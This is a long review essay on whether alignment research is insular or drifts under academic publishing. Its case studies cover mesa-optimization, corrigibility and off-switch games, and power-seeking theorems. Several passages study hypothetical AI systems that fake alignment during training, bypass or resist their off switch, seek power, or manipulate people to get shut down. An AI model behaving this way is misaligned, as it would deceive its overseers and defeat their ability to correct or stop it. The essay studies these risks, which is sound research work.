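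One reader with publishing experience agreed. People had often told this reader that a subject was unpublishable, and they were rarely right, although unfamiliar ideas took more work to explain and justify. The same reader thought computer scientists were too dismissive of speculative and conceptual research, which is much of what alignment theorists produce. Someone else replied that this dismissiveness probably follows from the emphasis on rigor, and that its harm is hard to see because people can point to the progress a rigorous field has made but not to what it missed by neglecting a vague idea.

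That reply identifies a weakness in every personal report about drift. A professor can truthfully say that journals accepted all their submissions and still have stopped thinking about problems that would have been hard to turn into journal papers.

In a discussion of when rigor should start, one participant suggested that a very new idea can be rough, since its author mainly wants to know whether it is promising, but that a long-running debate in which people talk past each other needs formal definitions or experiments. The participant's example was mesa-optimization, the possibility that training produces a system that pursues goals of its own. Under this rule, a theorist could begin on a forum and move to a journal later, and would be insular only if they never made that move.

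### Why nonprofit researchers said they did not publish

Krueger (2023), in *Publish or perish*, described a few conversations from the previous year with people in the non-academic safety community, by which he mainly meant the circles around the Alignment Forum, LessWrong and effective altruism. He had urged them to write up their work for machine learning conferences and journals, and they gave three reasons for not doing so:

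1. Everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.
2. They did not know how to write machine learning papers.
3. They were too busy, and nobody wanted to do it.

Krueger answered that they were overlooking people they had never met, some of whom might have valuable expertise, and that they could learn to write papers or hire someone to help. He concluded that incentives were the problem, and that funders should pay only researchers whose work outsiders could read. The first reason is close to a definition of insularity, because it treats a group's own members as a sufficient audience. The other two are practical problems, and a competent editor could solve most of the second.

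Krueger also suggested, in what he called a cynical thought, that keeping research out of journals protects the people who do it, because newcomers have to approach them personally and more skilled researchers can't easily show that their work is wrong or obsolete. A commenter objected that anyone can follow a link to a forum post, while many journals charge for access. Another pointed out that unpublished ideas are easier to steal and get fewer citations. A third thought it far more likely that people exaggerated the drawbacks of publishing because writing papers is boring, or that the drawbacks really were too great. Krueger replied that he was not accusing anyone of bad motives, and that the protection exists whether or not anyone intends it.

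The sharpest disagreement was about how much useful work is lost to academic publishing. A full-time alignment researcher with an interest in neuroscience estimated that, for some people and projects, getting results into a machine learning conference would cut useful output in half. The loss could be much larger if planning to submit changed what they chose to work on, which is how drift by choice would begin. This researcher had published no peer-reviewed alignment papers in two years of full-time work, but was confident that far more neuroscientists knew the ideas than would have if the same time had gone into journal articles. People who had published papers sometimes remarked that no one outside their own team and the referees had read their work as closely as this researcher had.

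A respondent who wrote for both journals and forums called this researcher unusually proactive and thought the typical member of the community would benefit from more review. The respondent wrote that it is easy to believe you are making progress on something that referees would quickly reject as incomplete or as a repeat of work you had never heard of. Another commenter added that most of the benefits of publication go to other people. Researchers who consider only whether a paper is worth their own trouble will therefore publish too little, even if they judge that honestly.

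One participant reported both failures. This person had shown forum posts to people working in machine learning, who replied that the posts had so little connection to code and mathematics that they could not even say the posts were wrong. The same person also complained that academic publishing pushes researchers toward tiny, clearly solvable problems and away from bigger, more important ones.

Krueger described his account as stylized, named nobody, and wrote both sides of the dialogue. He is also a professor, and professors would benefit if funders demanded papers, just as people who defend forum posts would benefit if funders did not. The exchange is still useful because the two sides agreed on much of what happens. Nobody claimed that most nonprofit researchers regularly submitted their work to outside referees, but the two sides disagreed about whether doing so would be worth the time.

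### What insiders tell interviewers

Celia Ford's December 4, 2025 article for Transformer is the best-known journalistic account of the insularity charge. Ford quotes six named interviewees and a former OpenAI employee who asked for anonymity. Two of the six are academics: Krueger and Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard. The others are Adam Gleave, who founded the safety nonprofit FAR.AI; Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center; Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the nonprofit Apollo Research; and Alex Altair, an independent researcher.

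Ford charges that a small community, concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, trains, funds, publishes and often dates its own members, so its ideas do not get the scrutiny they deserve. Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for a new research team, gave the most concrete example. He had to check strangers from scratch, and taking someone he already knew was "so much easier". Critics of nonprofits describe this same practice of admitting people who are already trusted, though Altair's motive was to save time, not to exclude anyone.

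Ford also reports good reasons for leaving universities. Gleave said that academic computer science is not set up to support the large teams and computing budgets that advanced models need, and Hilton pointed out that people who expect AI to transform the world within two years may feel they cannot spend their time writing papers. Some academics also now hand their reviewing to ChatGPT. The argument about computing matters much less for theory, since theorists can work on a definition or a proof without training a large model. The argument about speed applies to theorists too, if they expect AI to transform the world that soon.

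Academics have had their own reasons for keeping away from alignment. Krueger told Ford that until recently most of them regarded it as "very fringe", and Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to convert them to a religion. Ford also cites Krueger's remark that some established researchers think LessWrong users are overconfident beginners, partly because the community there has endorsed claims that depend on unstated assumptions, for example that AI systems will be rational agents. In the original discussion, Krueger added that many of these arguments point to important intuitions and could be rescued if they were properly formalized. Theorists would have to do that work, and the shutdown theorems are an attempt at it.

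Several readers of Transformer thought Ford's article was unfair or out of date. One wrote that most scholars in MATS, a large training program for safety researchers, publish at a main conference, and that the others do not because academics are uninterested in their subjects. If that is right, some of the apparent insularity has the same cause as disciplinary drift, because researchers stay out of journals when editors and reviewers are not interested in the problem they work on. Another reader doubted that academia would look less insular in a fair comparison. Apart from noting that academics also tend to date each other, Ford's article does not compare the two groups.

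Ford reported that Coefficient Giving, Transformer's main funder, had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, including both universities and nonprofits. Ford is unlikely to have exaggerated the charges to please Coefficient Giving, because the article criticizes the funder's own circle. The money complicates the contrast between universities and nonprofits, because a professor and a nonprofit researcher may both depend on the same donor.

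*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which FAR.AI published, gives rough numbers for opinions like these. The interviewer spoke to 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked, among other things, whether the safety community had made any big mistakes. Eight said it was too insular, but they meant different things:

- Two thought it had dismissed the concerns of AI ethics researchers too quickly.
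- Two wanted more contact with academia, because work shared only on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum gets less review and is of lower quality on average.
- Two thought that people with backgrounds in computing and mathematics undervalued other disciplines, especially the social sciences.
- Two objected to jargon such as "p(doom)", meaning someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.

Two more criticisms were about secrecy and motives. Ajeya Cotra thought that some groups, such as MIRI, were too secretive, and the activist Holly Elmore suspected that the insularity was deliberate. The count that best matches the charge against nonprofit theorists is therefore the two who wanted more contact with academia, rather than the eight. That count is a minimum, since the interviewer did not raise every topic with everyone, and people who did not mention academia may have agreed.

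Nine of the 17 thought the community had relied too heavily on certain theoretical arguments about AI risk, and four extended the criticism to its research. Two of them specifically criticized MIRI's use of idealized models of agents. Adrià Garriga-Alonso expected little help with safety from infra-Bayesianism, John Wentworth's research and parts of singular learning theory, which applies geometry to the study of how models learn. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI, arguing that theory was the best anyone could do before there were capable general-purpose models to experiment on.

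This is a dispute about relevance, and the people best placed to answer were at MIRI. The interviewer approached several of them, but none was available. The question about mistakes also covered only the safety community, so interviewees had no obvious reason to bring up drift in universities. Given that question, one would expect a result like eight complaints about insularity and none about university drift even if drift were more common.

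These sources also rely on some of the same people. Krueger wrote all three posts about academia and publishing, was one of the 17 interviewees, and spoke to Ford, whose article also quotes Krueger's three reasons. Gleave spoke to Ford and to the FAR.AI interviewer, and commented on an early draft of the interview report. A reader who treats the posts, the article and the interviews as separate confirmations would count some opinions several times, which is the mistake Nguyen finds in epistemic bubbles.

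### An outside description

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, social scientists Ahmed, Jazwinska and colleagues (2024) studied how social, intellectual and organizational practices hold the AI safety community together. They examined its web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that the groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety have merged into a single "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They also argue that recruitment and research reinforce each other. For example, a student might join a reading group, get career advice from the same circle, take a job at an AI company and read safety papers on the community's forums.

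The study supports the first two steps of the argument for insularity, that members share readers and friends and that newcomers come in through people already inside. It does not show the last step, that errors go unnoticed as a result, because the researchers set out to describe the community, not to check its theorems. They also chose not to study parallel communities in depth, so the study cannot show that AI safety is more closed than an ordinary discipline such as physics or economics, which also has its own summer schools, prizes and shared values.

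Ahmed and colleagues also find members of the community in companies, universities and policy organizations, so a theorist's workplace doesn't determine whether they belong to it. A theorist in a university department can be part of the community and rely on it for readers, while a nonprofit employee with a background in mathematics may still have critics outside it.

The researchers have their own viewpoint. Their paper appeared in a special issue of the journal First Monday, which dblp, a database of computer science publications, lists as "Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power". When someone shared the abstract on LessWrong, one reader complained that it was hard to read and its main point hard to find. That complaint neither answers the criticism nor dismisses the critics as untrustworthy, so it doesn't help show whether the community is an echo chamber.

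Ahmed and several of the same colleagues also studied how people in alignment go about their work, according to an announcement by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Such research could measure drift more directly if researchers followed how people chose and changed their problems over several years.

### Who knows the vocabulary

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, measured how widely alignment terms are known by emailing a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The survey received 111 responses (about 10%), and about two-thirds of those who gave their occupation were academics. Respondents rated their familiarity with four alignment terms and four machine learning terms on a five-point scale. The table gives the share who had never heard of each term or had only heard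 of it, starting with the least familiar.

| Term | Field it comes from | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Alignment | 77% | 80% |
| Instrumental convergence | Alignment | 63% | 70% |
| Scalable oversight | Alignment | 58% | 63% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Machine learning | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | Machine learning | 41% | 44% |
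| AI alignment problem | Alignment | 33% | 30% |
| Logistic regression | Machine learning | 2% | 0% |
| Machine learning algorithms | Machine learning | 0% | 0% |

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same useful things, such as staying switched on, and it underlies the shutdown problem. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks that people struggle to judge for themselves. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but the detailed results imply that 37% or more knew at least a little about it.

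The machine learning terms provide a baseline, because experts are often ignorant of specialized ideas within their own field. Among respondents, 41% knew next to nothing about Markov random fields, a standard way of representing how variables depend on each other. The relevant comparison for instrumental convergence's 63% is therefore 41%, not zero. Coherent extrapolated volition is an even weaker test, because a researcher could do excellent work on alignment without needing that proposal.

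Still, a theorist who uses "instrumental convergence" without explaining it will lose many competent readers. Those readers may well be interested in the subject, since 77% of Field's respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Someone could reach them by restating the idea, without the jargon, as a claim about optimal policies or rational choice.

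Field also found that the people least concerned about catastrophe were the least familiar with alignment terms, and suggests that better explanations could change minds. But people who are already worried have more reason to learn the terms, so the correlation could arise even if knowing them persuades nobody. Field randomly assigned respondents short readings to see whether their views changed, which is a better test of persuasion.

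The survey provides little evidence about what safety researchers know of other fields. Field reports that they were somewhat less familiar with difficult machine learning concepts, which would fit the insularity charge, but very few of them took part. The shares in each occupation fit a total of 86 respondents, eight of them safety researchers. Their average ratings of nine statements about AI are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of the eight rated those statements. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge with which Field was also affiliated. The 10% response rate is a problem for the larger group too, since people who ignore emails about AI safety probably know its vocabulary less well than those who answer them.

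### Who writes what, and with whom

Publication counts avoid low response rates, but they cover only published work. For *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Kirchner and colleagues collected alignment papers and forum posts and used software to group them by textual similarity. They found several subfields growing in parallel, with different leading researchers and different habits of communication. Their data predate ChatGPT, so the study now mainly describes the field when it was much smaller.

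Clusters of this kind show that people write about different things in different places, but not whether authors in one cluster read the others, or whether a forum post contains a mistake that a referee would have caught. Kirchner and colleagues also trained a program to recognize alignment research, and it found relevant articles missing from their collection. A nonprofit could reduce one form of insularity by using a similar tool, or a current language model, to search for earlier versions of its own results.

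Co-authorship is better evidence of contact, because people who write a paper together have usually talked. Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied more than 6,000 papers from a dozen machine learning and language-processing conferences and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two fields, so contact depends on a small number of people and would fall sharply if they left.

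Whether 80% is high depends on the relative sizes of the two communities. If people chose co-authors at random, 50% of pairs would be within a community if the two were equally large, and 82% would be if one had 90% of the people. The concentration of links among a few papers is therefore more informative.

Neither result compares universities with nonprofits. The conference data count safety papers without separating them by type of institution, and they exclude research that appears only on the Alignment Forum. Safety and ethics researchers may also write separately because they study different problems. Language-processing researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability rediscover existing methods. That would be a more serious problem than a lack of co-authorship between the groups, but confirming it would require comparing the methods.

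Broader counts measure theory even less directly. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* reports a Georgetown University estimate that safety research grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022 but remained about 2% of AI research. The article lists robustness, fairness and transparency among the field's main challenges, so the total probably includes much work on present-day systems. If theorists had moved from the shutdown problem to these topics, a count like this would not show it, because both come under safety.

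### How far to discount academic work

Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, tried to estimate how much academics contribute without intending to. Effective altruists had often called alignment neglected because very few people worked on it explicitly. Leech argued that many more worked on neighboring subjects such as robustness and transparency, and that some of their findings would apply to very advanced AI.

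The model starts with between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. Leech then estimates four quantities: the share of AI work on capabilities (*C*), the share on short-term safety (*S*), the part of capabilities work that also helps short-term safety (*CS*), and the part of short-term safety that also helps long-term safety (*SL*). The relevant share of academic work is

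*C* × *CS* × *SL* + *S* × *SL*.

To illustrate with invented values, suppose that 90% of AI work is on capabilities and 5% of that also helps short-term safety. Suppose also that another 5% of AI work is directly on short-term safety, and that 10% of all this short-term safety work carries over. The relevant share is then 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.95%, which is equivalent to 855 out of 90,000 academics.

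These people are not trying to solve alignment, so Leech assumes that their work is worth 80% less per unit than work aimed at solving it. For comparison, Leech cites a roundup of about 110 researchers who published on AI safety in 2019, most of them in or near the effective altruism movement. With the invented values, the 80% discount determines the result.

| Discount on adjacent academic work | Equivalent number of dedicated researchers | Compared with 110 |
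|---|---|---|
| 10% | 770 | 7 times as many |
| 80% | 171 | 1.6 times as many |
| 98% | 17 | About a sixth as many |

Commenters proposed values across this whole range. One thought that not knowing about the larger risk might make someone's research anywhere from 10% to 98% less useful. Another gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right, but thought that alignment probably needs focused attention and that the dedicated community was doing about 70% of the valuable work. With the invented values, that share would mean a discount of about 95%.

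Leech also looked for examples of academic contributions, which are more informative here than the headcount because several are theoretical. AIXI (2000) is a mathematical description of an ideal learning agent, and Gödel machines (2003) are an idealized design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved the change is an improvement. Both came from academia and study the kind of idealized agent that later interested MIRI. A critic answered that Leech had found nine academic contributions over two decades, while conceding that two from the dedicated community in a single recent year seemed more significant than any of them. Leech replied that the nine were only the ones that had come to mind. Nobody in the exchange had a systematic list, and different judges would have ranked the contributions differently.

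In a later assessment, Leech wrote that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound", and hoped that someone would replace the headcount with a measure of progress on the real problem. Leech had also left out several advantages of universities, such as experienced supervisors and government funding. Leech was a doctoral student at the time and disclosed this as a conflict of interest. One critic doubted the value of the supervisors, arguing that many who advised students on safety had little of interest to say about long-term alignment.

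The discount applies to people in neighboring fields, not to alignment specialists, wherever they work, so the dispute is not between universities and nonprofits. Leech counted university researchers who worked explicitly on alignment as part of the dedicated community, and estimated that perhaps a third of that community's work took place at universities.

It does not measure drift either. The model would treat someone who has always studied robustness for its own sake the same as someone who left the shutdown problem to work on robustness. The first has not drifted from alignment, however little the work helps with it, while the second has drifted if the new work is a poor substitute. Telling them apart requires a record of what each person set out to do.

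The commenter who suggested the range from 10% to 98% found the high end hopeful. If academics' work is much less useful mainly because they do not have the larger problem in mind, explaining the problem to them could be worth more than hiring more specialists. The commenter's example of how to explain it was Victoria Krakovna's list of cases in which AI systems followed their instructions literally but defeated the purpose. Leech had found the list helpful when talking with skeptical experts.

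## Alignment problems that changed when written up for journals and conferences

Comparing an early statement of a problem with the version that later passed review can sometimes show whether researchers abandoned the problem, which counting researchers cannot show. Critics say that two alignment problems, inner misalignment and corrigibility, changed for the worse when they were written up for AI conferences. A theorem about power-seeking also passed review, but it left open what it implied about real systems.

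### From inner misalignment to goal misgeneralization

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which MIRI supported, introduced the term mesa-optimization for trained systems with goals of their own. The paper counts a system as an optimizer only if it searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap holds water in a bottle but does not search, so it is not an optimizer. If a trained neural network does run such a search, its internal objective may differ from the one its designers trained it on. Closing that gap is the inner alignment problem, while the outer alignment problem is to make the training objective match what the designers want.

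In a toy example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It then enters a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. If it learned to seek red things, it will skillfully navigate to those objects instead of the doors. The researchers also worried about a worse case, deceptive alignment, in which a system understands the training objective and pursues it only as a means to some other end. Such a system could do well throughout training, whatever its own objective was.

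In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran experiments on cases like the red doors. Most of the team, including David Krueger, worked at universities, and the International Conference on Machine Learning published the paper in 2022. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it has to get past obstacles to reach a coin, and always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. In another test, an agent that had learned to find a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time.

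They called this goal misgeneralization and defined it by behavior, so an observer can identify it without knowing what is happening inside the network. The observer compares two explanations of the path an agent follows in an unfamiliar environment: the agent is pursuing some reward function, or it is a device following an unoptimized policy. If the first explanation makes the path more probable on average, but the agent earns little of the reward it was trained on, its goal has misgeneralized.

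Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, went further by dropping Hubinger and colleagues' assumptions about internal structure. Under their definition, a system can have a misgeneralized goal without representing any goal, though it must be capable of doing what its designers intended. In one example, they gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues in which it had to ask the user for two unknown numbers before working out an expression. When they then asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?" Shah and colleagues describe its goal as asking at least one question before answering. Under Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 definition, researchers could call this inner misalignment only if they first found a search process inside Gopher guided by some objective.

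Researchers could run experiments on the behavioral version. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better at pursuing the coin when just 2% of training levels had it in a random place. The behavioral version also led to new theory. An agent's regret in an environment is the gap between its score and the best possible score there. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for the highest average score allows goal misgeneralization, while training to minimize worst-case regret does not. In its experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, though they did not always find the policies that minimize worst-case regret.

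The behavioral definition no longer stated the deceptive case clearly. An agent that runs past a coin reveals its mistake the first time someone moves the coin, and more varied training corrects it. A deceptive system could pass the varied levels too, as long as doing so served its purpose, and would meet the behavioral definition only once it had started to misbehave. With the 2019 definition, researchers at least know what to look for inside the network before then, although finding it is much harder than testing behavior on a changed level.

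Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, argues in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* that alignment researchers wasted time, and sometimes confused themselves, by adapting their concepts to suit machine learning researchers. His main example is goal misgeneralization. The term implies that there is a correct way to generalize and that the system missed it, but Ngo thinks the real difficulty is that correct generalization is not well defined. In the game CoinRun, "reach the coin" and "go right" both fit every training level, and only the designers' intentions make one of them correct. The designers can easily say which goal they meant in CoinRun, but if they train a system to be helpful, they may not know what that should mean in situations they have never imagined.

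The criticism extends to Ngo's own work. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adopted the new term but discussed it under the heading of goals that networks represent internally, which restored part of the original concern. Ngo now values that paper much less. Ngo concedes that mainstream machine learning researchers are good at pushing alignment researchers to be more precise and to build on existing literature. Ngo is also less sure that the criticism applies to "out-of-context reasoning", Owain Evans's term for a model's use of information from its training that is not in the prompt, because putting the idea in machine learning terms seems to have helped people do interesting experiments.

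Ngo calls these rough reflections and doesn't name anyone the new term misled. Some indirect evidence suggests that the new term has displaced the older one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) divides the ways training can go wrong into goal misspecification, which it equates with outer alignment failure, and goal misgeneralization. Someone who learned the subject from those two terms could easily miss the question of whether a system is searching for anything internally.

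University referees are unlikely to be the main cause of the change. Shah already preferred to think about the problem in terms of behavior and generalization, and everyone who wrote the most general definition worked at DeepMind, a company. Ngo blames Open Philanthropy and other groups for pressing alignment researchers to engage with machine learning on its own terms. Shah and colleagues also made the change openly, listing the removal of the structural assumptions among their contributions.

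### From corrigibility to the off-switch game

Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that would accept correction even if its designers had made mistakes in specifying its goals. They considered giving it one utility function while its shutdown button is unpressed, and another that rewards shutting down once someone presses it. They proved that if the reward for shutting down is too low, the agent will give up some utility to prevent a press, and if it is too high, the agent will give up some to cause one. In the second case, it might even do deliberate harm so that its programmers switch it off. Balancing the rewards exactly makes the agent indifferent to a press, but then it has no reason to keep the button working.

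They had also already rejected the idea behind the off-switch game, which is to make the agent uncertain about what it should value. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximize people's internal satisfaction and let it learn what produces that. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would also resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people, because it is uncertain only about the details of its goal, not about whether its programmers chose the wrong one.

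*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses that kind of uncertainty as its solution. All four authors were at the University of California, Berkeley, and a leading AI conference published the paper in 2017. In the game, a robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. Its goal is to do what the human wants, but it is uncertain how much the action is worth to her.

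For example, suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts immediately, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits for a human who never makes mistakes, she will allow the action when it is good and switch the robot off when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational human is never worse than acting immediately or switching itself off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

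If the human makes the wrong choice at a rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad, the robot can expect 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e* from waiting. This falls to 2 when *e* is 0.4. Above that rate the robot does better by bypassing its switch, and the threshold is lower for a robot that is more confident the action is good.

| Chance the action is good | Value of acting immediately | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Error rate above which waiting stops paying |
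|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |

In this example, the robot defers only while the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot acting alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this kind of result, saying it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to show a big red off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool. Their model favors deferring more than a model with a fixed error rate would, because the human in it makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Someone who chose wrongly 40% of the time at stakes of 10 would do so about 1.7% of the time at stakes of 100.

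"The Off-Switch Game" openly presents its game as an alternative formulation of the shutdown problem. Its advantage is that the robot has a positive reason to keep its switch, because a press tells it something about what the human wants. But Soares and colleagues wanted a switch that works even when the designers have built the agent wrongly, and the game assumes that the robot has the right goal and sound beliefs about what the human wants. The game also lasts only one round and leaves out the requirement that any new agents the system builds obey shutdown commands.

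In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) challenged the assumption that the designers make no mistakes. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader framework behind the game. Carey was an assistant research fellow at MIRI, according to MIRI's *New paper*. In Carey's example, a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the human values. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the system value the disastrous outcome at +54 instead of −50. The disaster and the error coincide in 5% of cases, and the system then takes the risky action whatever the human tells it. These cases reduce the expected value by 2.5, which is more than all the other cases can add, since no outcome is worth more than 2.

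A shutdown command does not help, because the faulty system has no incentive to obey. If its programmers hard-code obedience, the human can achieve an expected value of 0.9, but the losses return if the system finds a way to avoid situations where anyone can give the command. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already named errors in the robot's model as a subject for future work. Carey thought their framework could quite feasibly describe a system with a small, verified shutdown module that works despite errors elsewhere. The dispute was therefore about the theorem's assumptions, not about whether academic language could express the original problem.

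The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) includes a reply by Stuart Russell, one of the game's creators, to a related argument from MIRI. MIRI had pointed out that an uncertain AI could refuse to shut down, keep studying people until it had nothing more to learn, and then act on its flawed idea of what they want. Russell answered that the AI would have to be certain of something very wrong, which could happen only if its designers had ruled out everything closer to the truth from the start. If they had ruled out the exact truth but allowed something 0.1% different, people would still get at least 99.9% of the value.

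Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, replied that any rule people can now state for learning human values would end up far from the truth. He added that even a perfect rule would not make an AI corrigible, but would solve a different problem by producing an AI that nobody needs to correct. The post's author thought the crux was whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that no further evidence would correct. The off-switch theorem cannot settle this, because it assumes that the robot's model is right.

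Researchers have since relaxed several of the game's other assumptions. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave let the game run for many rounds. A robot told to shut down in the first round may stay on because it could propose something better in the next. Letting the human say "wait" restored obedience, but other small changes, such as making human feedback reduce the payoff, broke it again. A commenter thought the original game assumed away most of what makes the shutdown problem hard.

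Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, showed that an AI may bypass its off switch even when the human is perfectly rational. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files, written for either an old or a new operating system. Only the assistant knows which system the code is for, and only the human knows which system she is running. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the average payoff is at most 1. The average rises to 1.75 if it runs code for the old system without asking and asks only about code for the new one. They also found that giving the human more information can make the AI defer less.

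Russell co-wrote the paper, so the group behind the off-switch game was still working on the shutdown problem eight years later and reporting limits on its own best-known theorem. That does not look like drift. But the newer game still assumes that the human and the AI share a goal, so it does not cover Carey's sign error. This work continues in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), which models a human of limited rationality, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), which shows that a robot may never become sure of a person's goal if her actions would serve another goal equally well.

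### A theorem about power-seeking

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alex Turner and colleagues, concerns an older informal argument that agents with very different goals will seek power. NeurIPS published the paper in 2021. Its theorem covers finite Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a fixed number of states and collects rewards. A policy is optimal if no other policy collects more reward. Turner and colleagues identified situations in which, for most reward functions, the optimal policy keeps the agent running and its options open.

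Suppose an agent can end up in any of four states, one of which is being switched off, and each state's reward is drawn at random from the same distribution. Being switched off will have the highest reward one time in four, so an optimal agent will stay on three times out of four.

Referees could check the proofs, including an appendix showing that the result is not true simply by definition. The appendix gives a small example in which a move leads to a state with more power (3/4 compared with 2/3 on the paper's measure) but is not more likely to be optimal.

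But a trained neural network is not an optimal policy for a randomly chosen reward function. Anyone who applies the theorem to a trained network has to argue that the network acts almost optimally for some reward function, and that training selects reward functions in roughly the way the theorem counts them. Thorstad's objection to Krakovna and Kramar's theorem concerned a similar step.

Turner's follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), describes the earlier result as one about optimal policies in finite processes and extends it to many other ways of making decisions. The newer result depends on whether changing a parameter, such as the decision-maker's goal, can redirect it toward different outcomes. It no longer requires optimality, but showing which parameters training is likely to produce still takes a separate argument.

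Langosco and colleagues cite the original theorem, along with the older informal argument, when they write that systems competently pursuing a misaligned goal may tend to seek power and deceive their operators. The word "may" makes this defensible, but a reader could easily assume that a theorem accepted by NeurIPS had established something about trained systems. Peer review had certified the proof, but researchers citing the theorem still had to argue that it was relevant to those systems.

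### Academic pressure inside a nonprofit

Nonprofit researchers can face the same pressure when they write for academic venues. In a 2018 account of MIRI's research, Nate Soares described its aim as "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. He complained in a footnote that no AI venue seemed to want papers reporting that researchers had been confused about something and were now a little less confused. Such insights are hard to present as impressive results because they usually sound obvious once stated. Soares apologized that every MIRI paper he had written for academic publication did "a pretty bad job" of explaining the original confusion and how the result had reduced it.

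One of Soares's examples is logical induction, a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements. The work mattered to him because nobody at MIRI could have written down any such theory a few years earlier, and he was not excited about any particular algorithm or theorem in the paper. He often met people who had read MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood why it had done the research.

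Steven Byrnes feared the reverse, that universities would describe their existing work as AI safety. Here, researchers with an alignment problem in mind wrote papers that looked like ordinary mathematics, so an outsider who read only the papers could wrongly conclude that the group had drifted. Soares had a reason to emphasize the drawbacks of academic writing, since the footnote was part of a defense of MIRI's decision to keep most new results private by default. But the footnote is more credible because it also criticizes Soares's own papers.

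### Papers that kept to the problem

Writing up an alignment problem for a journal does not always change it. Thornley's shutdown theorems, published in Philosophical Studies in 2024, build directly on those of Soares and colleagues. Decision theorists traditionally study how people do choose or how rational agents should choose. Thornley argued for expanding the field to include the shutdown problem by adding a third branch, "constructive decision theory", about how people want artificial agents to behave and how to create agents that behave that way.

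*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson 2024), published in the same journal, proposes building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Goldstein and Robinson argue that developers could implement this with reinforcement learning, and that a system's attempts to get itself shut down could warn people about dangerous capabilities. Soares and colleagues had objected that an agent that wants to be shut down might manipulate or harm people to get them to shut it down. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome this objection, and they compare it with corrigibility. Whether or not they are right, they address the problem that Soares and colleagues originally posed, along with the objection.

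Neither paper needed an experiment on a current system to look like a contribution to philosophy, which supports the view that the risk of drift depends on the discipline. But two papers in one journal are too few to show that philosophy departments are generally less prone to drift.

### What nobody observed

Comparing papers gives weaker evidence that publication changed a problem when different people wrote the papers. The teams that defined goal misgeneralization and the off-switch game had not stated the original problems, and they may just have been interested in something else. Critics also picked these cases because they thought something had gone wrong, so the cases are not evidence of how often publication changes a problem.

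Successive drafts by the same authors would be better evidence. Langosco and colleagues say in a footnote that an earlier version of their paper used the term "objective robustness failure", and that they took "goal misgeneralization" from Shah and colleagues, so in this case the new name came from other alignment researchers. Referee reports could show which later changes reviewers asked for, but not what choices the authors made before submitting. Nobody knows what the same people would have written without a conference in mind, so a critic can't show that academic publishing prevented a better paper on inner misalignment.

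## Results from nonprofits that outsiders could not check or did not accept
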